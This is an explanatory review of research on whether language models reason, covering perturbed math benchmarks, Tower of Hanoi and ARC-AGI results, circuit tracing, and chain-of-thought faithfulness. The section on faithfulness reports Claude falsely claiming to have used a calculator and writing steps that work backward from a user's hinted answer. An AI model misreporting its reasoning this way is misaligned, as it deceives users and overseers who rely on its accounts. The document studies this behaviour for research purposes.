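GSM8K is a set of more than 8,000 school math problems that need only basic arithmetic. By 2024 the best models solved about 95% of its test questions, but the questions were so widely available that the models might have seen them in training. To check, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 of the questions into templates with replaceable names and numbers (*GSM-Symbolic*, 2024). They generated 50 versions of each and tested 25 models on them.

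They also made some problems longer. In one, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs

10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 = $31

An added clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes:

10 × 0.60 + 15 × 0.50 + 35 × 0.30 = $24

A further clause takes 25% off any bill above $10, which brings the cost down to $18.

Other problems contained a clause that made no difference to the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and the small model Llama3-8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

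The table shows how five of the models did. Phi-3-mini and Gemma2-9b-it are small open models, and o1-mini and o1-preview were OpenAI's first reasoning models.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
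| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models don't reason logically but try to copy reasoning steps from their training data. The results for new names and numbers are weak evidence for this. GPT-4o's score barely changed, and o1-preview's drop of 3.3 points could easily be luck. If its true accuracy was 92.7%, the standard error of its score on 100 independent questions would be

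√(0.927 × 0.073 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.026

or 2.6 points. Ivanova and colleagues made a similar objection to the results as a whole, and Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops aren't statistically significant on those assumptions. But they reject the assumptions, because they think a reasoner who truly understood a question would get every version of it right. That standard is too strict if it rules out careless mistakes, which people who understand arithmetic also make.

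The small models did much worse on the longer problems, but o1-preview did slightly better with two extra clauses than without them. If models could only copy familiar solutions, o1-preview, the best model, should have done worse too.

The irrelevant clauses are the best evidence for the sceptics, because every model in the table did much worse with them. Several models did no better even after seeing eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause. In the models' defence, school problems rarely contain useless numbers, so a solver may reasonably assume that the small kiwis matter. But this doesn't excuse o1-preview's mistake on another problem, in which Liam buys school supplies that now cost $291 in total and the extra clause is that prices were 10% lower last year. Asked what Liam should pay now, o1-preview answered $261.90, which is last year's price.

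### Numbers still mislead newer models

Two years later, irrelevant clauses still caused errors, but apparently fewer. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) tested models on new clauses of the same type, written by Claude Opus 4.7, and accuracy fell by roughly 10 points. GPT-4o had lost about 32 points in the 2024 experiment, though the models and clauses were different. The 2026 experiments also intervened in the models' internal workings. Outsiders can do this only with open models, so the result probably doesn't apply to the leading commercial ones.

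To find which part of the clause lowered accuracy, the study also compared the misleading clauses with filler that contained the same numbers but gave no reason to calculate with them, such as a remark that Oliver is wearing a shirt with a 5 on it. This filler lowered accuracy by 6.7 points when the model answered directly and by 5.2 points when it wrote a chain of thought first. Filler without numbers had no detectable effect, so the extra length wasn't the problem. The models seem to have been somewhat prone to using any number they were given, and more so when it looked relevant. They were relying on a surface cue, but it accounted for only a small part of their performance.

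Letting a model write a program doesn't remove this weakness. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found that solving the GSM-Symbolic problems with code was less robust than the alternatives it tested. The model could already do the arithmetic reliably in a chain of thought, so the program helped little. And if the model misread the problem, running the code accurately didn't correct the mistake.

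### A sum disguised as a question

de Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Deception*, tested whether models could ignore the meaning of words when told to treat them as symbols. Each prompt contained a dictionary that replaced digits and arithmetic signs with other symbols, followed by an addition written in those symbols. In one prompt, "what" stood for 3, "is" for 4 and "France" for the plus sign. The text "what is the capital of France, answer in one word" then meant 34825 + 6071, so the right answer was 40896, not Paris.

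The symbols ranged from meaningless strings of letters to words that formed a tempting question. At every level, each model did five additions ten times each, for a total of 50 attempts. The table shows how often each model gave the correct sum.

| Symbols | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless letters | 94% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Unconnected words | 90% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
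| An ordinary statement | 82% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| A request for a longer text | 60% | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| A question with a one-word answer | 40% | 94% | 88% | 40% |

o1 and R1 are reasoning models. (GPT-4o and R1 have the same score in four of the five rows, which may be a coincidence or an error in the published table.)

The models answered the disguised question in only a few of their failures. With the most tempting questions, R1 did this in 10% of attempts and o1 in 6%. GPT-4o never did; it always tried to do the sum but got it wrong 60% of the time. The meaning of the words evidently interfered with the translation or the addition even after the model had understood the task.

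de Leeuw and colleagues conclude that language models have no genuine reasoning capacities, and suggest that a chain of thought may make things worse by repeating the misleading words. Their own table doesn't support either claim very well. o1 had the best results and writes a chain of thought, whereas GPT-4o isn't a reasoning model and tied for the worst score on the hardest prompts. A system that gets 94% or more of the sums right at every level can clearly separate a symbol from its usual meaning most of the time. There were also only five sentences per level, and some contained instructions such as "answer in one word", which de Leeuw and colleagues admit could have affected the results. Still, the experiment shows that the meaning of irrelevant words can have a large effect on some models, and that being a reasoning model didn't protect R1.

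### Misleading content affects people too

Most people would be slower to do the disguised sum than an ordinary one, and some would make mistakes. People hesitate when naming the ink colour of the word "red" printed in green, which psychologists call the Stroop effect. They also judge arguments partly by whether they believe the conclusion. Many accept that if all roses are flowers and some flowers fade quickly, then some roses fade quickly. The conclusion is plausible but doesn't follow, because the flowers that fade quickly might not include any roses.

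Mirzadeh and colleagues write that a schoolchild with a real understanding of mathematics wouldn't vary so much when only the names change. To test this, one would have to give children the same questions and compare how much each group's score falls:

extra drop = (model before − model after) − (people before − people after)

GPT-4o's accuracy fell 31.8 points, from 94.9% to 63.1%, when the problems included an irrelevant clause. Neither GSM-Symbolic nor the disguised sums included a human comparison, so the following figures for children are hypothetical. If children fell from 90% to 80% on the same problems, the model's drop would be about 22 points larger than theirs, and its reasoning would be more fragile. If they fell from 90% to 60%, the model's drop would be only about 2 points larger.

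A fair test would also match the conditions, letting people use scratch paper if the models write a chain of thought and telling both groups or neither that some information may be irrelevant. Even then, the comparison would only show whether models are more easily misled than people. People's mistakes undermine the argument that anyone who is misled by content can't be reasoning, though they don't make a model's mistakes harmless.

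### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025 a team at Apple started a more public argument about whether reasoning models can follow a long plan. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave models four puzzles of adjustable difficulty. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, which starts with a stack of disks on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

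To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the n − 1 disks on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, this gives

M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1

M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1

Three disks take 7 moves, 10 disks take 1,023 and 15 disks take 32,767.

Shojaee and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, among others. On the simplest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on moderately difficult puzzles, but on the hardest ones both types scored close to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at 7 or 8 disks. As they approached that point, they also began writing shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt made no real difference.

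Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the puzzles required longer answers than the models could output. He estimated that each move took about 10 tokens, and Claude had a budget of 64,000 tokens. The table applies his estimate and adds the chance of a perfect solution if a model has a 1% chance of error on each move.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Chance of no mistakes |
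|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | practically 0 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically 0 |

The output limit explains why a model couldn't list the moves for 15 disks, but not why it failed with 8. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit. He suggests that models cut their answers short on purpose, and mentions one that stopped to avoid making the answer too long. Shojaee and colleagues point out that the first wrong move usually came early, at about move 40 of 255 with 8 disks. A model that only stopped early would have made no wrong moves before stopping. They also removed puzzles with more than 12 disks from the revised paper.

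Accumulated mistakes better explain the collapse. At an error rate of 1% per move, a model would make its first mistake after about 100 moves on average, and Shojaee and colleagues found that the first mistake typically came within the first 100 or so moves with 10 disks. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation by asking models for the first part of a 10-disk solution and gradually increasing the number of moves requested. The disks had shuffled labels, so a memorised solution wouldn't help. Accuracy collapsed again, and its decline matched a formula for small random errors adding up. The paper therefore doesn't attribute the collapse to a failure of reasoning.

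However, a constant error rate doesn't explain why models write less as a puzzle gets harder, or why Claude made mistakes before move 50 with 12 disks after getting more than 100 moves right with 10. Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 choose its most probable token every time, to remove randomness, and it still collapsed at 8 disks. But this doesn't rule out accumulated mistakes, because the most probable token can also be wrong.

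### Reruns of the puzzles

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed that a small model can solve a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, if software divides up the work. For each move, the software gave GPT-4.1-mini, which isn't a reasoning model, the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned one move and the new position. The software repeated each request until one answer had come up three more times than any other. It also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these often came from faulty reasoning.

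If each answer is correct with probability p, and all the mistakes agree on the same wrong move, the vote picks the correct move with probability

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)³)

If one answer in 1,000 were wrong, the vote would fail about once in a billion moves. The chance of any mistake in the whole solution would then be about 0.1%. Without voting, a perfect solution would be practically impossible. In the actual run, the system made every move correctly.

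This shows that a model can apply the rule correctly at every step of a very long solution. But the researchers supplied the strategy, kept track of the position and came up with the vote, so the result doesn't show that the model could have done those things itself. A person solving a physical Tower of Hanoi also gets some of this help, since the pegs show the current position.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) told Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position and asked for only a few moves at a time, so it couldn't reach its output limit. It still began to fail at around 8 disks, so the output limit was not the only problem. Two copies of the model working on the puzzle together did worse, struggling with as few as 4 disks and often moving back and forth without making progress.

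The critics were right about River Crossing, another of Apple's puzzles. Several actors and their agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With the three-person boat Apple used, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. The original paper counted models as failing when they didn't solve these cases. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these cases from the revised version, but replied that models had already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves.

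Later results weaken that reply. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with a two-person boat, the kind Apple had used for three pairs. It also solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. These are long but easy, because one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, in 197 crossings (99 over and 98 back). The hardest puzzles for Gemini had only four or five pairs and a boat for three, and few sequences of moves solve them. The number of moves is a poor measure of how much reasoning a puzzle needs.

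Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would solve the 15-disk tower. He says they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran few trials. This is weak evidence of reasoning, since the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model could have memorised. But Apple's test is also a weak measure of reasoning, because it asked models to carry out step by step a procedure that anyone with a computer would automate.

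Newer models can solve harder puzzles than older ones, but they still fail when the difficulty rises far enough. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on nine kinds of puzzle. GPT-5 Pro could reliably solve most of them up to the fifth or sixth level of difficulty, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview was second best. On the harder kinds, Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically failed between the first and third levels. Even GPT-5 Pro did worse at higher levels. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3.0 Pro still did well when researchers disguised planning problems to hide their familiar form, which is evidence against the idea that the model only recognises well-known puzzles.

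On balance, the Apple experiments show that the reasoning models of early 2025 were unreliable over hundreds of dependent steps. This matters for any long task, but it doesn't mean the models couldn't reason, since a person reciting 1,023 moves without a board would probably make mistakes too.

### Puzzles made of coloured squares

All of these tests use familiar types of problem, which a model may have practised in training. In 2019 the researcher François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI to test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule. In the original version, each task shows a few pairs of grids made of coloured squares. The solver has to find the rule that all the pairs follow and apply it to a new grid. For example, the first grid in each pair might contain several blue shapes, and the second only the largest of them, coloured red. The solver would then have to produce a grid containing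 only the largest shape from the new grid, coloured red. The tasks need no language or specialist knowledge.

The test remained unsolved through several years of competitions. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a report by the organisers, the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% that year, but nobody won the $600,000 grand prize. The organisers took this as strong evidence that "the solution does not yet exist". According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a preview version of OpenAI's o3 did remarkably well shortly after the competition ended. Critics replied that it had used a huge amount of computing. De Leeuw and colleagues cite an argument by Pfister and Jud that a system can solve these tasks by trying enormous numbers of possible rules, which would make a high score poor evidence of general intelligence.

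ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but harder rules. The best score rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests. A Turing test judge who wanted to expose the best models with puzzles would therefore need a newer kind. In 2025, some people argued that language models couldn't pass a rigorous Turing test because a competent judge would include ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and the models would fail them. The argument was reasonable when the best score was 3%, and Turing's rules do seem to allow such puzzles, since the interrogator in his paper sets the witness a chess problem.

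*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls ARC-AGI-3 the first major change to the benchmark's format since 2019. The earlier versions give the solver all the information at the start, but ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player might press a button, see a square move to the left, and find out much later that the aim is to match two shapes. The player has to explore, work out the goal, remember what each action does and plan ahead. The score also depends on efficiency compared with people, so a system that wins a game only after thousands of random moves gets little credit.

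*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people could solve every game, while the best models scored below 1% in March 2026. The paper's revised version puts the best score at 0.50%. The gap then narrowed quickly. The ARC Prize Foundation reported a score of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, the software around the model, which treats every company's model alike. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with the foundation's Provider Adapter harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, the information available to it at each step. The difference between the two scores therefore doesn't reflect progress over time.

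Which score is fairer depends on what the added software does. A game can last many turns, and a model that forgets what it has learned has to relearn it. People remember this without help, so it seems fair to give the model a general-purpose memory. But if engineers designed the software around the known structure of the games, they would deserve some of the credit for solving them. The 62.7% score is better for comparing models. The 99.9% score shows that Astra could handle the individual steps when it had the right information, much as GPT-4.1-mini could handle each move of the Tower of Hanoi.

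### Problems from research mathematics

Mathematicians can also write new problems that require far more knowledge than an ARC puzzle. FrontierMath is a collection of such problems from the research institute Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. It then solved the only problem that no model had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes the best models because it is too easy for them.

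The two scores aren't directly comparable, because Epoch replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) says the update dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Faulty questions may therefore have caused some of the early failures, but they can't explain the high score on the corrected set.

FrontierMath problems have known answers, so an answer could get into a model's training data. This is much less likely with open problems, which have no known solution. Epoch has a set of 68 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős, and AI solved 2 of them in a run with a fixed budget. Even this small number is impressive if the solutions are new, since a model can't remember a proof that nobody has written. But it could still have found most of the argument in an obscure paper. The other 66 problems don't show that models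 reason worse than people, because mathematicians hadn't solved them either.

### Which cues could still explain the results?

A single giveaway word can't explain the ARC results, because the puzzles contain no words. Remembered answers are also unlikely to explain the official scores, because the foundation doesn't publish the puzzles it uses for them. Unintended help like Hans received can't explain the results either, because software presents the puzzles the same way to every model.

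Heavy training on similar tasks is harder to exclude. *ARC Prize 2024* lists public tools that generate practice puzzles in the ARC format, and a developer could use them to train a model on a huge number of examples. The model might then learn the kinds of rule that the puzzle designers tend to choose, such as filling in a symmetrical pattern, without learning to find rules in general. It would still solve unpublished puzzles correctly, but that ability might not be much use elsewhere.

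The scores from July 2026 partly fit this explanation. The best score on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 was 92.5%, but Claude Opus 5 scored only about 30% on the interactive games, which people can usually play without having practised the format. But the games also require exploration and memory, which the static puzzles don't test, so a model with a general ability to find rules could still do badly. Scores on the games rose quickly after the games' release, but the scores alone can't show whether the models had improved in general or their developers had trained them on similar games.

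Practice can build real ability in a model, just as a student who has solved hundreds of geometry problems is usually better at geometry. A good test would show how far that ability extends beyond the practised problems. The best evidence would come from a format that nobody outside the test's design team has seen, given to models and people on the same day, before any developer could train for it. ARC-AGI-3 came close to this in March 2026, and the models did far worse than people. To find out whether the gap in learning something new has closed, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with another unfamiliar format and current models.

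## What happens inside a model when it reasons?

A model could give the same answers to a puzzle whether it reasoned or followed a cue that nobody has noticed, even if the puzzle's format is completely unfamiliar. Researchers with access to the model's internal workings can look for the intermediate step that reasoning would require, alter it, and see whether the answer changes.

### Features, circuits and interventions

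While a model processes text, each of its neurons (the simple units in its layers) has a level of activity. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most take part in several unrelated tasks. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or a number ending in 5. A circuit is a group of features or neurons that influence one another as the model produces an answer.

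*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers trained a second network to imitate Claude's internal activity using 30 million features. For each prompt, they drew a graph of which features strengthened or weakened others. The graph describes the second network, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, they suppressed or strengthened particular features in Claude itself and checked whether the answer changed as the graph predicted. This test is needed because a Texas feature, for example, might become active whenever a prompt mentions Dallas but have no effect on the answer.

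The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude answered "Austin" when asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. A person would first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. Claude might have done the same, or it might have seen Dallas and Austin together so often that it simply associated one with the other.

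In the graph, Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin", but there was also a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it gave answers that weren't capitals.

They then replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found using a similar prompt about Oakland. Claude answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer. But the California features might already have contained "Sacramento", in which case the researchers had inserted the answer along with the state. Later experiments on newer models tested this possibility.

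Reasoning in two steps also requires less memory. Suppose a model knows which states 300 cities are in and can answer ten kinds of question about each state. Memorising every answer separately for each city would take

300 × 10 = 3,000 links

while going through the state would take only

300 + 50 × 10 = 800 links

This may be one reason why training produces intermediate steps, though a direct link can still be useful for a common question.

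### A rhyme chosen in advance

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude, although it writes one token at a time, sometimes chose a rhyme before starting the line that would end with it. After a line ending in "grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, Claude wrote a different line that led up to "habit".

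When the researchers inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 other poems, Claude ended the line with that word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because Claude doesn't always plan or because the method missed some of its plans. Planning a single line is very different from planning a three-month project.

### Two routes to 95

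In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) looked at how the same model adds 36 and 59. One route estimated the sum as near 92. The other used a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Neither route is enough by itself, but any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the first route narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, say, the answer must be 95 because it is the only number in that range ending in 5.

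Claude also used the rule about 6 and 9 outside ordinary sums. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it predicted the year 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens. But the researchers found the same two routes as before and no sign of this method. They suggest that Claude learned to explain addition from explanations in its training data, and learned to do addition by a separate process.

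### When do small rules amount to reasoning?

Arithmetic in other models also depends on many narrow rules. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) tested four open models on short problems such as 226 − 68, with no chain of thought. In Llama3-8B, about 3,200 neurons for each operation were enough to explain most of the correct answers. The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to simple rules, or heuristics. One neuron, for example, responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180. Each neuron slightly raised the probability of certain answers, and together they usually made the correct answer the most likely.

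When Nikankin and colleagues disabled all the neurons for one kind of rule, accuracy on the problems that rule applied to fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. The other rules still favoured the right answer. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 relevant neurons in each layer brought accuracy close to zero. The researchers concluded that the models used a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a memorised list of answers.

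Even a large bag of heuristics is different from Block's table of conversations. If the numbers and their sum all lie between 0 and 1,000, the number of possible additions is

1,001 + 1,000 + … + 1 = 501,501

A model that does addition with a few thousand neurons that follow simple rules can't have a separate neuron for each sum. It has to combine the rules, so it can answer sums it has never seen.

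The rules also differ from surface cues. The numbers in the problem determine that the answer ends in 5, but a professor's preference for option C doesn't make C correct. If each rule in a set narrows down the answer for a relevant reason, and the rules work together on new problems, using them seems close enough to reasoning to be called that. People do something similar when they recall that 6 plus 9 is 15 instead of counting.

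The school method still has the advantage of working for numbers of any length, because it repeats one small step. A rule about results between 150 and 180 is useless for a sum in the millions. Llama3-8B also made mistakes within its usual range. It had relevant rules for the problems it got wrong, but they gave too little support to the correct answer.

Nikankin and colleagues thought that models might need fundamental changes in training and design to get better at mathematics. They were perhaps half right. The basic design has stayed the same, but models have improved enormously, largely because developers began training them to write out their steps.

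### Does a chain of thought give the real reasons?

Claude gave its false account of the addition after it had answered. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it, so it might be a better guide to how the model reached the answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer.

Lindsey and colleagues found cases where Claude's stated reasoning matched its internal computation and cases where it didn't. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, its circuit computed the square root of 64, as its stated reasoning said. Suggesting a wrong answer in the prompt didn't change the result. But Claude couldn't compute the cosine of 23,423 itself. In one case it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, when it had apparently guessed.

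In another case, the problem required multiplying that cosine by 5, and the user wrote in the prompt that they had already worked out the answer as 4. Claude worked backward from this hint. It divided 4 by 5 internally, wrote that the cosine was 0.8 as if it had calculated it, and then multiplied by 5 to reach 4. When the researchers suggested other answers, Claude's written steps consistently led to those instead.

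Larger experiments plant hints such as the professor's preference in multiple-choice questions, without looking inside the model. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), for example, a model first answers a question normally, then sees it again with a hint that favours an option chosen at random from those the model rejected. The experiment counts only the cases in which the model switches to the professor's option. A simple measure of honesty about the hint is

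disclosure rate = switched answers that mention the hint ÷ all switched answers

If a model switches on 50 questions and mentions the professor in 20 of them, its disclosure rate is 40%.

A low rate shows that the explanations are incomplete, but not necessarily that the rest of the reasoning is false. A scientist might reconsider a problem because a colleague disagrees with her, find a real mistake, and explain it without mentioning the colleague. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without naming the hint. It also points out that a model may mention a hint that didn't influence its reasoning. The experiments used small and medium-sized models, so they don't show how often either happens in leading models.

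Reasoning models seem to describe their reasoning more faithfully. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were substantially more faithful than comparable models that weren't trained to reason. The experiment used only one benchmark and one kind of hint, which exploited the models' tendency to agree with the user. *Lie to Me* also covers other work, which found that a model can appear faithful but still omit key factors from its stated reasoning, and that this problem varies sharply between model families.

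In experiments on Claude models, researchers also altered the chain of thought directly by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or rewording it. If the answer stays the same after most of the reasoning is removed, the model probably didn't need that reasoning. If an inserted mistake carries through to the answer, the model must have used the step that contained it.

People misreport their reasons too. In experiments on choice blindness, participants choose one of two photographs of faces, and the experimenter secretly gives them the other. Many don't notice, and explain why they preferred the face they had rejected. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) compares such cases with Claude's account of how it does addition. Dehaene and Naccache, who are neuroscientists, think people do have insight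 into their own thinking, but mostly when it is slow and step-by-step.

A false explanation therefore doesn't prove that a model or a person didn't reason. But false explanations are a problem for an expert Turing test judge who asks both witnesses how they reached their answers, because either might sincerely or plausibly describe a method it didn't use.

### Steps that never reach the page

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for reasoning that a model does without writing it down in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the paper Dehaene and Naccache were commenting on. They drew on global workspace theory, which holds that most of the brain's work happens in specialised processes outside awareness, but a small amount of selected information becomes available to all of them. According to the theory, people can talk about this information and use it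 for deliberate reasoning.

To look for something similar in Claude, the researchers measured how small changes in the model's middle layers affected what it was likely to say, immediately or later. They averaged the effects over 1,000 texts:

J = average of (change in the final layer ÷ small change in a middle layer)

Each layer's state consists of many numbers, so J is a table of such ratios, called a Jacobian matrix. The researchers could use this table to list the words that the model's current internal state made it more disposed to say. Averaging over many texts helped them find concepts that Claude could talk about if the occasion arose, even when it was about to say something else.

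When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appeared in the list, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. The researchers made similar swaps on 50 two-step questions. The answer changed as predicted 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

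The researchers also tested the objection about Sacramento, that a swap might work by inserting the final answer. If so, swapping the intermediate concept should take effect at the same depth in the network as swapping the answer. The intermediate swap took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model used the intermediate concept before working out the answer.

Claude didn't need these patterns for everything. The researchers gave it a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French".

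| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Give the word for "hello" in that language | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |

Claude could evidently write Spanish without using the pattern that it needed to name the language or answer questions about it.

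In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the ten strongest patterns of this kind at each position in the text. At the strongest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions hardly changed. This supports Fodor's doubts about benchmarks, since a model could do well on the multiple-choice questions after losing much of its ability to reason in several steps. Suppression also reduced performance on school maths problems less when Claude could write out its working. A written chain of thought can apparently replace some of the model's internal reasoning, even if it isn't a complete record of that reasoning.

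Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that Claude has the full workspace that the theory attributes to the brain. They didn't identify separate specialised processors, and within a single pass through the network, information doesn't loop back as it does in the brain. They also take no position on whether Claude has subjective experiences. Their tool mainly finds concepts with one-token names, and it can list "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how the model relates them. This is a serious limitation for studying higher-order reasoning, which depends on relations.

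### From short questions to long arguments

These experiments show that language models can reach an answer through real intermediate steps, often while also using shortcuts, but not how common such reasoning is. Lindsey and colleagues chose examples in which their method worked, and even in those examples their graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. When a swap fails, the model may have used a shortcut, or the researchers may have missed the pattern it used. In a related experiment, Gurnee and colleagues found that swaps failed mostly when the original concept was only weakly present in their list of words.

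The findings don't seem to be limited to Claude. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, in the same set of commentaries as Dehaene and Naccache, reports replicating some of the findings on an open-weight model. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model.

These findings are harder to extend to long arguments. The clearest cases involve two or three steps, such as going from a web to a spider to its legs. A proof or a month-long project requires a model to write down hundreds of steps, return to earlier ones and correct its mistakes. Models could do this by repeating the kind of short inference found in these experiments, but they would also have to choose the right inference each time, and the experiments show much less about how they choose.

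## Which kinds of higher-order reasoning already match the human level?

To find out whether a model reasons as well as a person, researchers have to compare its results with people's, one ability at a time, because experiments inside the model can't show this. On written tests, the best language models now match ordinary adults at reasoning about nested beliefs, and probably at analogies too. They seem worse than people at knowing when they are wrong, and they learn almost nothing lasting from one conversation to the next. Some researchers think models have reached human-level intelligence despite these weaknesses, but whether they are right depends largely on what "human level" means.

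### Beliefs about beliefs

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people think and feel. In a standard test for children, Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue cupboard, and somebody moves it to a green one while he is out. A child who says that Maxi will look in the green cupboard hasn't separated Maxi's belief from the facts. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) describes a study by Michal Kosinski in which GPT-4 solved 75% of such tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do.

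Harder tests involve more nested mental states. In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) count the reader's own judgement as the first mental state. "Ben wants Anna to believe that he doesn't know about the party" is a fourth-order statement because the reader judges, Ben wants, Anna believes and Ben knows. They wrote seven new stories with three to five characters each, along with true or false statements up to the sixth order. They collected 29,259 answers from adults in Britain, each of whom judged only one statement.

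| Order | Flan-PaLM | GPT-4 | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| 3 | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| 4 | 79% | 73% | 82% |
| 5 | 77% | 82% | 98% |
| 6 | 71% | 93% | 82% |
| Overall | 84% | 89% | 90% |

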